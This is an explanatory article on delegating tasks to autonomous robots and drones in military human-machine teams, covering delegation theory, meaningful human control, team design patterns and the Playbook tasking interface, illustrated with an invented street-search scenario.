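# Delegating Tasks to Autonomous Systems in Military Human-Machine Teams

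## What it means to delegate a task to a military machine

Delegating means giving another party a task and some authority over how to do it, while keeping responsibility for the outcome. Officers have always delegated to soldiers. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tried to extend this relationship to ground robots, drones and ships' control systems that can plan and carry out part of a mission without a person steering them. Much of this research comes from TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research, and from groups in the United States and at Linköping University in Sweden.

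The commander sets the mission and answers for it. The operator tasks and supervises the machines, and in a small unit one person may do both jobs. These people and the autonomous systems that share their task form a human-machine team, which some writers call a human-agent team. Verhagen, Neerincx and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*, use a slightly stricter definition, in which interaction becomes teamwork once the people and the machines depend on each other's work and the machine can act to some degree on its own initiative.

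### A street to search

The following example and its numbers are invented. A patrol leader, the commander, and an operator have two ground robots, UGV 1 and UGV 2 (uncrewed ground vehicles), and a drone, UAV 3 (uncrewed aerial vehicle). The team has to search twelve houses in 60 minutes. Each house takes a robot 8 minutes, plus 1 minute of travel. Each robot's battery lasts 90 minutes, and radio contact may drop.

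*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) uses a fairly realistic scenario in which an explosion hits a block of flats. Teams of three soldiers and five unarmed, dog-shaped robots respond. The robots' work includes searching a house semi-autonomously and continuing after the network fails.

### Remote control, a fixed division of labour, and delegation

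The operator could drive UGV 1 by joystick, watching its camera picture and steering it through each door. This is direct control, in which the operator gives fine-grained commands and quickly sees the effect of each one. The armed drones that the United States used widely after the attacks of 11 September 2001 worked this way. People decided on every weapon release, which is why, in van Diggelen and colleagues' account, those drones did not set off the debate about human control of autonomous weapons.

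Van Diggelen and colleagues give three reasons why armed forces want an alternative to remote control. Radio contact may fail, in a tunnel or because an enemy jams it. Events may move too fast for a remote driver, as in defence against hypersonic missiles. There may also be too many machines for the available people. In the street search, a robot in a cellar may lose its link, and one operator cannot drive two robots and fly a drone at the same time. The operator may also be occupied with their own survival. During a delegated mission, an operator can still switch to remote control for a few minutes when a robot meets something it cannot handle.

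A second alternative is for the manufacturer to fix the division of work between person and machine in advance. The robot might always map rooms, for example, while the operator always identifies people. This works as long as the mission is what the designer expected. If the street is full of families, or the radio link fails, the patrol leader cannot change who does what. Some systems shift work between person and machine during use, but the designer chose the triggers, so the patrol leader still does not decide. In their 2007 paper *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, Miller and Parasuraman compare both kinds of automation with the way people delegate to one another. They argue that delegation avoids many of the problems of both because the user decides during use how to divide the work.

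To delegate a task, the patrol leader gives UGV 1 a row of houses, says what to avoid and when to report, and leaves the robot to work out the order and the route.

### What passes from one party to the other

Christopher Miller's *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (2005) describes delegation as handing over a task with its subtasks, some authority to decide how to perform it, some resources, and some authority over their use. Each of these can be larger or smaller, which Miller illustrates with a business trip. An assistant told only that the boss must be in Los Angeles on Monday has a broader task than one also told which booking site to use. An assistant who needs approval for each booking has less authority. And an assistant who can commit $5,000 of the company's money controls more than one who must ask about anything over $100.

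Miller ranks authority on a scale from "full", where the subordinate need not even report back, to "none", and delegating with no authority is the same as not delegating. The definition also excludes orders that spell out everything. Miller (2014) points out in *Trust and Delegation* that such an order becomes programming, and whoever writes it has to foresee every contingency and possible failure.

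Falcone and Castelfranchi give a more formal account in *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999). Agent A delegates to agent B when A needs or likes an action of B's and includes it in its own plan. They write this as Delegates(A B τ), where the task τ is a pair (α, g) of an action α and the resulting state of the world g. Delegating an action always means delegating some result of it, and delegating a result always means delegating at least one action that produces it, though A may not know which.

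Under this definition, B need not know about the arrangement. Suppose a police drone happens to be circling the street, and the patrol leader counts on it to spot anyone who leaves by the back. Falcone and Castelfranchi would call that weak delegation, since A only exploits what B was going to do anyway. Strict delegation requires an agreement in which A and B both believe that A wants τ, that B has the power to achieve it, and that B has committed itself to A to do so. Military tasking needs the strict form, because a patrol leader who merely expects a robot to search house 7 receives no refusal to act on if the robot cannot do it, and cannot show afterwards that the robot accepted the task.

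Sources disagree about whether delegating a task also transfers responsibility for it. *High-level Mission Specification and Planning for Collaborative Unmanned Aircraft Systems using Delegation* (Doherty, Heintz and Kvarnström, 2013) defines delegation as assigning both authority and responsibility to another agent, which may be a person or a machine. In its Linköping framework, an aircraft can delegate a decision back to its ground operator. In Miller's account, the supervisor keeps overall responsibility. The disagreement is partly about wording, since searching house 7 can be the robot's job while the patrol leader answers for what happens there. But only the job can pass to a machine. *IMMENS* (Barnhoorn, Rakhorst-Oudendijk and colleagues, 2022), a paper on Dutch naval ships, lists the ability to carry accountability among the things that people, but not machines, bring to a crew. Miller's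 version is the safer basis for a military scheme.

### Miller's six requirements

In *Delegation Architectures*, another 2005 paper, Miller observes that people have been getting results from other autonomous agents, namely other people, for millennia. Miller derives six requirements for a delegation relationship from that experience.

1. The supervisor keeps overall responsibility for the outcome of the joint work, and keeps the authority that goes with it. The patrol leader can call off the search.
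2. The supervisor can give instructions at any level of detail, from a loose guideline to a step-by-step procedure, within what the subordinate is able to handle.
3. The subordinate knows the field of work and can act in it. The more it knows and can do, the more the supervisor can hand over, including higher-level decisions.
4. The supervisor knows what the subordinate can and cannot do. Where there is doubt, the supervisor either withholds the task or gives more explicit instructions and watches more closely. If nobody knows whether UGV 2 can climb stairs, the operator should not send it to an upper floor and hope.
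5. The two parties share a language for tasking. It has to be easy to use, fit different situations and time pressures, and refer directly to tasks, goals, constraints (limits on how the machine may carry out a task) and the state of the world and the equipment. That both sides share it is, for Miller, the most important property.
6. The act of delegating defines a window of authority within which the subordinate may act. The window can have conditions, such as checking in before using a certain resource. A wider window takes more work off the supervisor.

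The fourth and sixth requirements together make the amount of delegation adjustable. A patrol leader who has watched UGV 1 clear six houses without trouble can widen its window for the next six and narrow it again when it starts to get dark.

This is an argument by analogy with human organisations, and Miller did not test the list as a whole. Neither of the two systems in the same paper was complete at the time. The analogy also has a weakness, which Miller took up nine years later. A football captain who calls a long pass does not have to tell the players not to shoot their opponents, because they share rules and priorities that no instruction mentions. A machine has only the ones that somebody has built in. Some of these exist already, for example in drones that return to a set point when they lose the control signal. A soldier on the street search would step aside for an ambulance crew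 without being ordered to, but the robot would do so only if someone had thought of ambulances beforehand. To meet the third requirement, a machine therefore needs much more than skill at the task, and a short order to a robot carries more risk than the same order to a soldier.

### Control that means something

A person's responsibility for a mission means little if they never had a real chance to decide anything. Military writers therefore also require meaningful human control, which means that people must be able to make, and answer for, the morally important decisions in a system's use. Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as any decision that affects human values, including privacy and safety as well as life and limb. Under such control, people make all of these decisions, with enough time and information to make them properly, and a machine may only carry out decisions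 that people made earlier.

That last distinction is hard to apply. A guided torpedo carries out a decision that its crew made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship follows a vaguer instruction, and an uncrewed vessel ordered to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat follows a vaguer one still. Van Diggelen and colleagues concede that nobody can draw the boundary exactly and that experts must judge how much freedom of interpretation the machine has. The vaguer the order, the more likely it is that people have delegated a moral decision along with the task.

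People can also exercise control either beforehand, by setting a rule, or in real time, by deciding when the problem appears. When they set a rule beforehand, they have time to think but must guess what the situation will be. In real time they know the facts but often lack the time to consider them. The patrol leader exercises prior control by ruling before the search that no robot enters an occupied house without permission. An operator who looks at the camera picture and gives permission exercises real-time control, which is lost once the radio drops, leaving only the rules set beforehand.

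### Why look for a general model

An engineer could write software for this street search alone, as many research groups have done for their own tasks. Haije, van der Waa and Veltman (2021), in the TNO memo *Connecting AI and HMT innovations*, complain that researchers often work in isolation and build one teaming capability for one task and one team, which makes the software hard for others to reuse. The problem has continued since then, as Verhagen and colleagues report that most of the test environments in a recent review of the field had been used only once or twice. These environments ranged from flat grid worlds to virtual reality, so even studies of the same question are hard to compare.

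The other reason is oversight. If UGV 1 breaks off its search and starts to follow someone, the operator will want to know why, and an investigator may ask the same question months later. If each vehicle has its own commands and its own definition of a task, they may be unable to reconstruct what was ordered and how the vehicle responded. With a common description, both can read what a person delegated and within what limits.

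Such a description needs an ontology, an explicit list of the concepts in a field and the relations between them, written so that both people and software can read it. Haije and colleagues give the example of an operator who wants a street searched "safely". The vehicle may have no concept of safety, only a setting that keeps it at least 1 metre from other vehicles. Somebody has to record that the word corresponds to the setting and judge whether 1 metre is what the operator meant.

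It is unclear how general the model can be, and TNO's experience suggests keeping expectations modest. According to the memo, trying to make every module generic from the start had proved extremely difficult and slow. The memo records a decision to begin with a small set of well-developed functions and to generalise others one at a time, after they had proved useful somewhere. It also expresses doubt that any such layer could offer services that are truly generic and still useful across many teams, so the realistic aim is a shared core that each new mission extends.

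### A short chronology

- 1998: Castelfranchi and Falcone (1998), in *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems*, argue that the ideas of agent, autonomy and cooperation all need a theory of delegation beneath them.
- 2000s: Miller and colleagues in the United States build prototypes of Playbook, an interface for calling up ready-made plans, for combat drones, small ground robots and mixed teams of vehicles.
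- 2010 to 2013: At Linköping, Doherty, Kvarnström and colleagues (2010), in *Research with Collaborative Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, make delegation one of their core concepts, and by 2013 the group has a prototype running on several of its aircraft.
- 2018: Van der Vecht, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *SAIL*, present TNO's Social Artificial Intelligence Layer, software that sits between people and autonomous systems.
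- 2021: TNO researchers publish DASH (Delegation to Autonomous Systems within Human-machine teams), a concept for handing tasks to machines under meaningful human control.
- December 2021: TNO has rebuilt SAIL from the ground up, and the memo by Haije and colleagues describes a language and an ontology that incorporate "generic delegation concepts" from the work on DASH.

The following year Barnhoorn and colleagues applied DASH to a frigate's command team, using goals, tasks, constraints and resources as the terms shared by the crew and the ship's system. The search for shared terms has continued at TNO. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) proposes levels of automation and reusable team designs as a common language for dividing tasks and control between people and automation.

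## Deciding which tasks to delegate and which people keep

Before the patrol leader gives any order, someone has to work out which parts of the street search a robot could do, what help it would need, and which decisions people must keep. Designers can do much of this long before a mission, but the answers depend on the team and its surroundings as well as the robot's skills.

### Describing the team and its surroundings

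*Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues, 2018) describes a team along five dimensions, each with several factors that affect what the machine must be able to do as a team member.

- Environment: how much the surroundings change and how well people can predict them. In a changing, unpredictable place it is harder to keep a shared picture of events, and harder to tell when the machine is reaching the limits of its abilities.
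- Mission: the length of the work cycles, how much the members depend on each other, the time pressure and the risk. A team that works together only briefly has little chance to adjust along the way, so it may need more training beforehand.
- Organisation: the distance between members, their number, the team's ability to change course, the differences in skill and rank, and the structure of the network. Trust matters more in a dispersed team, and members build it by sharing what they know.
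- Dynamics: whether the team is permanent or formed for the occasion, and whether it is commissioning, preparing, acting or debriefing. In a newly formed team the machine has little time to get to know its human colleagues.
- Communication: who talks to whom, how rich the messages are and how good the link is. On an unreliable network a machine should send relevant information whenever it can. On a reliable one it can wait until the recipient is less busy.

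TNO applied these dimensions to three cases. In one, base surveillance, a swarm of drones watches the ground around a small temporary base. The drones have similar skills, so one can quickly replace another. They normally choose their own sensors, plan their flight paths and decide what to send to the base commander, who has little to do and so knows little about what is going on. When a drone detects something unusual, the commander must understand the situation and decide what to do, often quickly. This is management by exception, in which the machine works alone and calls on a person only when something needs a decision. The main requirement here is a fast way to bring the commander up to date.

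In the house search, one soldier and one ground robot search several houses in succession, so they can prepare, act and review many times and improve as a pair. They depend heavily on each other. The soldier has to know when the robot is likely to assess a situation poorly, and the robot has to behave consistently. Work agreements, which are recorded commitments about what a team member must or must not do under a stated condition, can help with this. Because the risk is high and the time pressure only average, van Diggelen and colleagues suggest that the robot regularly send updates and ask for confirmation, while taking the soldier's state of mind into account. The pair also needs thorough training, since it often has to start at once in an unpredictable place.

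In mine hunting, a ship's crew works with a swarm of underwater vehicles to find and dismantle sea mines. The team is long-standing, the environment changes little and there is usually plenty of time to prepare. But communication under water is poor, so a vehicle may have to solve a problem without contacting anyone. The crew and vehicles therefore need shared assumptions and work agreements that also cover unexpected events.

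The invented street search is as risky and unpredictable as TNO's house search, but the robots may lose radio contact, as in mine hunting. A robot in a cellar may then be unable to ask for the confirmation that the house search calls for. The patrol leader therefore has to decide beforehand what a robot does if it gets no answer. For example, it could leave the house and mark it as unsearched.

The five dimensions work as a checklist, with no scale or scoring rule. The evidence for them is the researchers' own experience that such analysis helped them design better interaction and identify common team functions. They did not compare their designs with ones made without this analysis.

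### Working out who depends on whom

The checklist describes the team as a whole. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) offer a finer method for decisions about single subtasks in *Coactive Design*, called interdependence analysis. They object to the usual practice of splitting a mission into tasks and assigning each one to a person or a machine, because the best performer may change with the situation and, in joint work, each party's actions depend on the other's.

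Johnson and colleagues define capacity as everything a party needs to perform an activity competently on its own, including knowledge, skills, abilities and resources such as battery charge. A party that lacks some of this depends on others. The dependency is hard if the joint activity cannot succeed without help, and soft if help would only make it more reliable or efficient. A robot that cannot push open a heavy door has a hard dependency on someone who can. If a UAV warns the robot that a car is blocking the road, the dependency is soft, because the robot would have found the car later anyway. Johnson and colleagues observe that managing soft dependencies well often separates great teams from good ones.

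The designer first splits the task into subtasks and lists the capacities that each requires. The designer then rates a possible performer as fully able (green), able but not fully reliable (yellow), partly able but in need of help (orange) or unable (red). The designer separately rates the support that other team members could give, which may be essential (orange), improve reliability (yellow), improve efficiency (green) or be impossible (red). These ratings are repeated with a different performer because there may be several workable ways to divide the roles.

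Finally, the designer decides what the parties must observe, predict and direct for the help to work. Observability means each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge. Predictability means each acts regularly enough for the other to plan around it. Directability means each can influence the other's behaviour, through an order or something milder, such as a warning. The following table applies this step to four subtasks of the street search, with invented ratings.

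| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can assist | Observe | Predict | Direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the next house | UGV 1, fully able | UAV 3, for efficiency | UGV 1 receives the drone's view of the road; UAV 3 receives the robot's position | UAV 3 knows the planned route | A warning from UAV 3 makes UGV 1 replan |
| Open a heavy door | UGV 1, partly able | Patrol leader, essential | The leader sees that UGV 1 is stuck; UGV 1 detects that the door is open | The leader knows that UGV 1 will stay still meanwhile | UGV 1 requests help; the leader tells it to continue |
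| Recognise a person in a dark room | UGV 1, not fully reliable | Operator, for reliability | The operator sees the picture and how sure UGV 1 is; UGV 1 receives the answer | The operator knows when UGV 1 will ask; UGV 1 knows how long to wait | The operator can make UGV 1 look again or withdraw |
| Decide whether to enter an occupied house | Patrol leader, fully able | UGV 1, for reliability | The leader sees the signs that people are inside; UGV 1 receives the decision | The leader knows what UGV 1 will do after a yes, a no or silence | The leader permits or forbids entry |

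A designer who simply gave the robot the task of recognising people might never provide the picture that lets the operator correct a mistake. The table also shows that if the radio fails, the operator cannot help and UGV 1 has only its own unreliable recognition. The designer could then make a soldier at the door the performer, or have the robot treat every doubtful shape as a person.

A remedy can create new dependencies. In an example from Johnson and colleagues, a guide dog makes up for a blind person's missing sight, but the person now needs a way to control where the dog leads. Similarly, once the operator checks pictures for UGV 1, the robot depends on the operator having time to look, which is less likely if UGV 2 sends a picture at the same moment. Sending the operator everything would not help, because too much information can be as harmful as too little.

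The ratings are judgements, and the people who do the work can correct them. Eight soldiers who tried out TNO's imagined mission with robot dogs in virtual reality pointed out that such a robot sees from a height of about 70 cm. It may miss a victim whom a standing person would notice from 180 cm. Johnson and colleagues illustrate the method with their results from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, in which 26 teams from eight countries attempted three tasks. The results are evidence that engineers can build a working system with the method, but a contest result depends on everything a team did, so it does not show how much the analysis contributed.

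### Finding the moral decisions

A robot may be able to do a subtask but still should not make the decisions it involves. Meaningful human control reserves every moral decision for people, so designers must ensure that people have the time and information to make those decisions. Van Diggelen and colleagues (2023) give the example of a self-driving car that suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult motorway traffic. The driver was never really in control but will take the blame, which the researcher M. C. Elish named a moral crumple zone. In the street search, UGV 1 might detect someone running out of a back door and give the operator three seconds to decide whether it should follow. That would be a bad design, even though a person would formally be making the decision.

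The designer therefore has to find the moral decisions early. Van Diggelen and colleagues do this through a moral risk analysis. The analysts write scenarios of the mission, including versions in which things go wrong, and list the values at stake. They then look for points where promoting one value would harm another. For example, a robot that inspects a house for signs of terrorism may sacrifice the residents' privacy for the safety of the neighbourhood. Soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians take part, and the analysts try to immerse them in the scenario so that they appreciate the conflict between values.

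For the street search, such an analysis would identify the decisions to enter an occupied home and to follow somebody who leaves. It might also identify less obvious ones, such as the seemingly technical choice of which houses the robots visit first, which matters if somebody in one of them is injured.

People cannot approve every action that might raise a moral issue. Some soldiers in TNO's exercise considered human control important but did not want the extra work of approving many of the robot's activities. The researchers concluded that making more decisions beforehand could help. Another option is to restrict where a machine may act alone. The Dutch-made naval gun Goalkeeper can fire without a person's approval, but crews use this mode only in open water against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. Van Diggelen and colleagues call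 the conditions in which a system behaves acceptably its moral operational design domain. Some systems have no such conditions, so nobody should use them.

A more controversial proposal is to give the machine a computational model of morality. In a light version, the machine only detects morally sensitive situations and leaves the decisions to a person. The operator would not have to watch constantly, but would never be alerted to any situations the machine missed.

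### Five patterns of human control

Once the designer knows which decisions people must keep, they can arrange when and how people make those decisions. *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* (Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass, 2025) describes five such arrangements as team design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems in how people and machines work together. Each pattern is harder to design and test than the one before, and makes it harder to say who is responsible.

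In Pattern 1, one person controls the machine in real time, either by steering it or by supervising it and stepping in when necessary. The person needs situation awareness, which is an accurate understanding of the surroundings and of what the machine is doing, including the legal and ethical aspects. For example, a soldier flying a small reconnaissance drone has to weigh the needs of the mission against the privacy of the people below.

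Under pattern 2, distributed real-time control, several people share this work because it is too much for one. A pilot and a sensor operator control the American MQ-9 Reaper drone from a ground station, often with a mission coordinator and an intelligence analyst. No one of them needs to know the whole situation as long as the group together does, so control depends on good communication.

In pattern 3, prior control, people give the machine precise instructions, which it carries out hours or even days later without further contact. Armed forces may choose this pattern because remote control is impractical, or because they need radio silence to avoid detection. Prior control requires anticipatory awareness, the ability to imagine the morally important situations that might arise. Suppose an operator programs a drone to film a village from low altitude along a route that avoids sacred buildings.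 If the drone comes upon a funeral procession that the operator did not foresee, people may have lost meaningful control. The Harpy, an Israeli weapon, receives the signature of a particular radar, circles for up to two hours and attacks if it finds that radar. The user therefore has to foresee only a short period, and the weapon is not meant for unpredictable places such as cities.

With pattern 4, goal-based control, people set a goal and the machine chooses the actions. People still need foresight, and they must also understand the system well enough to predict how it will pursue the goal. Car navigation easily meets this requirement because drivers know the roads and know that the system follows basic traffic rules. The tiny drones in the 2017 fictional film *Slaughterbots* fail to meet it. Each drone receives a picture of a face and kills the person who matches it. Its operator would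 have to know how it treats lookalikes, half-hidden faces and bystanders, which van Diggelen and colleagues consider unlikely. They also admit that no sharp line separates a precise action from a goal.

Pattern 5 is human-machine teaming, in which people and machines coordinate when they need to and otherwise work without contact. In the example, two robot dogs scout a building ahead of two soldiers, who investigate what the dogs find. The soldiers must stay ready to step in, and they need justified trust that the robots will do the right things and coordinate when necessary, which grows slowly through joint work. Van Diggelen and colleagues judged that the technology was not yet good enough for this pattern. Language models have improved greatly since then, but soldiers would still need to build trust in a more capable robot by working with it.

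The designer chooses what people control, when they control it and who does so. Each choice has three options, which gives 27 combinations. Van Diggelen and colleagues selected the five patterns from these to cover the classes of military system that feature most in the debate. They advise using a higher pattern only for a compelling reason, such as a fast tempo, radio silence, poor communications or many machines. Unpredictable surroundings and high risk are reasons to choose a lower one.

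Both kinds of reason apply to the street search, so one pattern would be a poor choice for the whole mission. The patrol leader can use pattern 4 to give UGV 1 the goal of mapping an empty house. For entry into an occupied house, the leader can keep real-time control and instruct the vehicle beforehand to stay out whenever the radio is silent.

With prior control, people may find out only after the mission whether they really had control, because that depends on whether their expectations were correct. The operator in the village example might give the same instructions on two days and have meaningful control only on the day without a funeral. A designer cannot remove this uncertainty, but can limit it with short missions, familiar areas and an instruction to stop when something unforeseen appears.

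### How experts tell kinds of control apart

Under the five patterns, the Harpy and the face-recognising drone fall into different classes, and only the drone fails the test. Not every expert sees such a difference. Between March and May 2024, researchers from TNO and two Australian institutions interviewed twelve experts for a study published in 2025. Four worked in human factors, four in engineering and AI, three in philosophy and one in the military.

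The researchers used the repertory grid technique, which draws out the distinctions people make in their own words. They presented eight systems, including a car, the Reaper, a radar-hunting munition, a face-recognising drone, a robotic teammate and a program that spreads propaganda. An expert looked at three systems at a time and explained how two were alike and the third was different. Each answer gave a scale, such as control beforehand versus continuous control, on which the expert then rated all eight systems from 1 to 5.

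The experts produced 156 such distinctions. The researchers sorted 111 of them into 17 shared ones, of which autonomy, destructiveness, the timing of control and physical embodiment came up most often. No distinction occurred to all twelve experts. To measure the overlap between two experts with sets of distinctions A and B, the researchers used the Jaccard index:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index is the number of distinctions that both experts used, divided by the number that at least one of them used. If one expert used three and the other four, with two in common, the index is 2/5, or 0.4. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical sets, and it averaged about 0.18 over all pairs of experts. The researchers knew of no other repertory grid study that had used this measure, so they could not say whether 0.18 is unusually low.

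They also measured how much experts using the same distinction differed in their ratings of each system. Moral sensitivity, trust, training and team membership were among the distinctions with the most disagreement. The disagreement over moral sensitivity is a problem for the rule that people make all moral decisions, because two designers could both accept the rule and reserve different decisions for people. Some experts thought it highly immoral to use the face-recognising drone because its recognition would be unreliable, while others saw no fundamental difference between it and the radar-hunting munition.

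Twelve people, only one of them from the military, cannot represent the field, and the researchers grouped the answers by hand. Even so, the disagreement is a good reason to list the specific decisions that people keep, such as whether to enter an occupied house, instead of reserving "moral decisions" in general.

### What the rules leave to the designer

Designers cannot take this list of decisions directly from international humanitarian law. The law requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish combatants from civilians and to weigh expected civilian harm against the military advantage of an attack, but it does not divide these judgements into steps for people and steps for machines.

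US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 covers autonomy in weapons. Van Diggelen and colleagues report that its 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's wording does not specify when a person must exercise that judgement or how much is appropriate. A Reaper crew exercises judgement when it approves a strike, and a Harpy user could argue that choosing the radar signature and the area beforehand is judgement too. Under British defence policy, the right form of human involvement similarly depends on the application and its context.

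People also disagree about which weapons count as autonomous. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls this lack of agreement a critical gap exposed by the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons, and argues for updating the existing definitions.

International rules are at an earlier stage. On 21 November 2026 a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons. According to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers weakened the agreement and left open whether future measures will be legally binding. More than 100 states had pushed for a new law. But Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian's reporting, notes that all 128 parties to the convention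 have to agree. The new mandate keeps this requirement. For now, the decision gives designers no list of choices that a person must make.

The American directive and the Geneva talks concern weapons, but the robots in the street search are unarmed. Neither determines whether UGV 1 may enter a family's home, film the people inside or follow someone down the street. The designer and the patrol leader themselves have to reserve those decisions for a person.

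## Choosing how much of the task to specify

Once the patrol leader knows which decisions people keep, the next choice is how much detail to give about everything else. The order to UGV 1 could be just "Search the street", or it could list every turn the vehicle has to make. Falcone and Castelfranchi treat a task as an action together with its result. The delegator, A, can describe the action, the result or both to B in any amount of detail.

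### Closed and open delegation

In closed delegation, A specifies the task completely and B only executes elementary steps. The operator might tell UGV 1 to drive forward 12 metres, turn left, push the door and cross the hall. In open delegation, A gives an abstract action, such as "search house 7", or just a result, such as a finished map of the house, and B works out the rest. Most orders fall between these extremes.

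An order can also leave open whether and when to act. "Withdraw if you hear gunfire" specifies the condition, while "withdraw if necessary" leaves UGV 1 to decide what counts as necessary. Even the stricter order leaves the robot some discretion, since it has to judge whether a sound was gunfire.

People often leave a delegated task open because it saves effort or because they lack a skill. Falcone and Castelfranchi stress a further reason, A's limited knowledge of the world. If a wardrobe blocks the hall of house 7, the patrol leader cannot write the steps around it without knowing it is there. Only the robot in the hall can find that out, so a closed order would fail at that point. Falcone and Castelfranchi conclude that delegating to an autonomous agent always requires some openness, because the agent must at least monitor and adapt its own actions.

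Leaving a task more open makes B's behaviour less predictable. To carry out an abstract task, B must look for a plan and sometimes choose between several, so A hands over those decisions too, perhaps without noticing. The better B is at solving problems, the more likely it is to do something A did not expect. For example, UGV 1 might reach the back rooms of house 7 through the neighbours' garden. The map would be just as good, but the patrol leader may have had reasons to keep robots out of that garden.

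When A gives B only part of a plan and leaves the details of that part open, there may be nobody who knows the whole plan. UGV 1 and UGV 2 each have their own route, and the patrol leader knows only how they divided the street. Anyone reconstructing the search afterwards will need records from all three.

The patrol leader also has to choose who checks the result. When UGV 1 reports that it has finished house 7, the leader can inspect the map, ask the operator to inspect it, rely on the robot's own check or skip the check. Falcone and Castelfranchi count the checks a delegator gives up as a source of autonomy for the delegate, separate from the openness of the task. A leader can therefore give a very open order and still keep considerable control by inspecting every map.

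### Five ways to give the same order

Miller distinguishes five kinds of instruction, each giving the subordinate a different duty. The following table applies them to the street search, using invented orders.

| Instruction | Order | The robots' duty | What they remain free to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "I want maps of all twelve houses within 60 minutes." | Achieve it by any available means, or report that they cannot | Who takes which house, the sequence, the routes and the search method |
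| Plan | "UGV 1 searches houses 1 to 6 in that order, and UGV 2 searches 7 to 12." | Follow the plan whatever the outcome, or report that they cannot | The path between doors, the speed and how to search each room |
| Things to avoid | "Do not enter an occupied house without permission." | Avoid them if possible, and report if not | Everything else, since this order does not even tell them to search |
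| Things to achieve | "Finish house 7 in the first 20 minutes, and send a picture from every doorway." | Achieve them if possible, and report if not | How to fit these requirements into the rest of the search |
| Priorities | "Finding injured people matters most, then finishing the street, then saving battery power." | Get the best result they can by these priorities | Which trade-offs to make, such as leaving one house to reach another |

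The difference between a goal and a plan matters most when something goes wrong. Suppose somebody lies injured in house 6. Under the plan, UGV 1 searches five other houses first and reaches house 6 after about 45 minutes, and it has still carried out its task correctly. A robot with the goal of finding injured people could go to house 6 first if it had any sign that someone was injured there.

Miller's wording for things to avoid is too weak for some military rules. A robot told to avoid an occupied house "if possible" must report when it cannot, but it is unclear whether it may then enter. When people have reserved a decision for themselves, the patrol leader should also instruct the robot to stop and wait.

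Miller intends people to combine the five. The patrol leader could ask for maps of all twelve houses within the hour, require house 7 first, forbid entry into occupied houses, and put injured people ahead of everything else. These instructions take four short sentences, and the robots can still divide the other eleven houses among themselves.

### How Playbook completes a short order

Playbook, the American interface for tasking uncrewed vehicles, is named after the book of moves that a sports team rehearses. A play is a named, reusable way of reaching a goal, which a person can call as is or specify in more detail. Miller gives the example of the "Hail Mary" in American football, in which several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws to one of them. The team can do this in many ways, but a running play would not be a Hail Mary however much ground it gained. Calling a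 play gives the players freedom within limits they already know.

*A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) describes how the software does something similar for combat drones. The software is built around a shared task model, a hierarchy of the tasks the vehicles can perform. The model records which subtasks each task must contain, which are optional and in what order they come. A ground attack, for example, must include flying in, attacking the target and flying out. It may also include suppressing the enemy's air defences, for which the model lists three methods: artillery support, a decoy or an auxiliary attack. The operator's screen and the planning software both use this model, so the operator and the software work from the same definition of "ground attack".

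The operator chooses tasks from the model and fills in details such as a location. A planner, the Mission Analysis Component, then breaks the remaining tasks into smaller ones until it reaches steps that the control software can execute. It tracks limits such as time and resources, and can grey out options that earlier choices have made impossible. If no plan fits, it reports the reason, for instance that a target is too far for the aircraft's fuel. In the street search, it would report that UGV 1 cannot search seven houses within the hour, because at nine minutes each they would take 63 minutes.

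In principle, an operator could specify a task in such detail that nothing was left to decide. Miller and colleagues show why this would be pointless, using the example of an order to set an aircraft's flaps to 3.17 degrees at 13:42:27.16. Nobody could know the aircraft needed this setting until a fraction of a second beforehand, so the plan would be out of date before take-off. They observe that the only practical examples of complete specifications are records of missions already flown.

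At the other extreme, "fly a mission" gives neither a pilot nor a planner enough detail. How much the operator must add depends on the software. A route planner may need waypoints, for example. Designers can also require a person to specify something the software could choose for itself, such as the target, an example given by Miller and colleagues. This is a simple way to keep a reserved decision with people, because the planner cannot finish the plan until somebody has made that decision.

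### The airfield example

The prototype opens with three plays: Interdiction, Airfield Denial and Suppress Enemy Air Defenses. If the operator selects Airfield Denial, the task model already gives the software the outline of the mission, which is to fly in, attack and fly out, possibly with an attack on air defences before or during the main attack.

The operator must then provide a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. Selecting one of these in a menu activates a map, where the operator marks its location. In terms of Miller's five types, the play is a very high-level plan, and the four points are things to achieve. The operator can also pick the aircraft or leave that to the planner.

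At this stage the operator can press "Finish Plan" and let the planner do the rest, or specify more of the plan. The operator can open the Ingress task (flying in), which consists of a take-off and one or more flights to a location. There the operator can choose whether the aircraft travel in formation or dispersed, limit the altitude at take-off, or set the waypoints, and can hand the unfinished plan to the planner at any time.

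A workable plan for several aircraft can take as few as five selections, one for the play and one for each of its four points. This is quick, but it leaves a great deal to the software, perhaps including whether to attack air defences on the way. A commander who considers that a moral decision should make it a required selection too.

The prototype supported only plans and things to achieve. An operator could not state a goal separately from a task, forbid anything or create a new top-level play. It was also meant for planning on the ground before a flight. According to Miller, a current challenge was getting the software to recognise, for instance, that an aircraft already in the air does not need to take off. Miller also acknowledges that nobody had rigorously tested with human operators whether these prototypes improved performance, although studies with a robot game called RoboFlag had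 begun.

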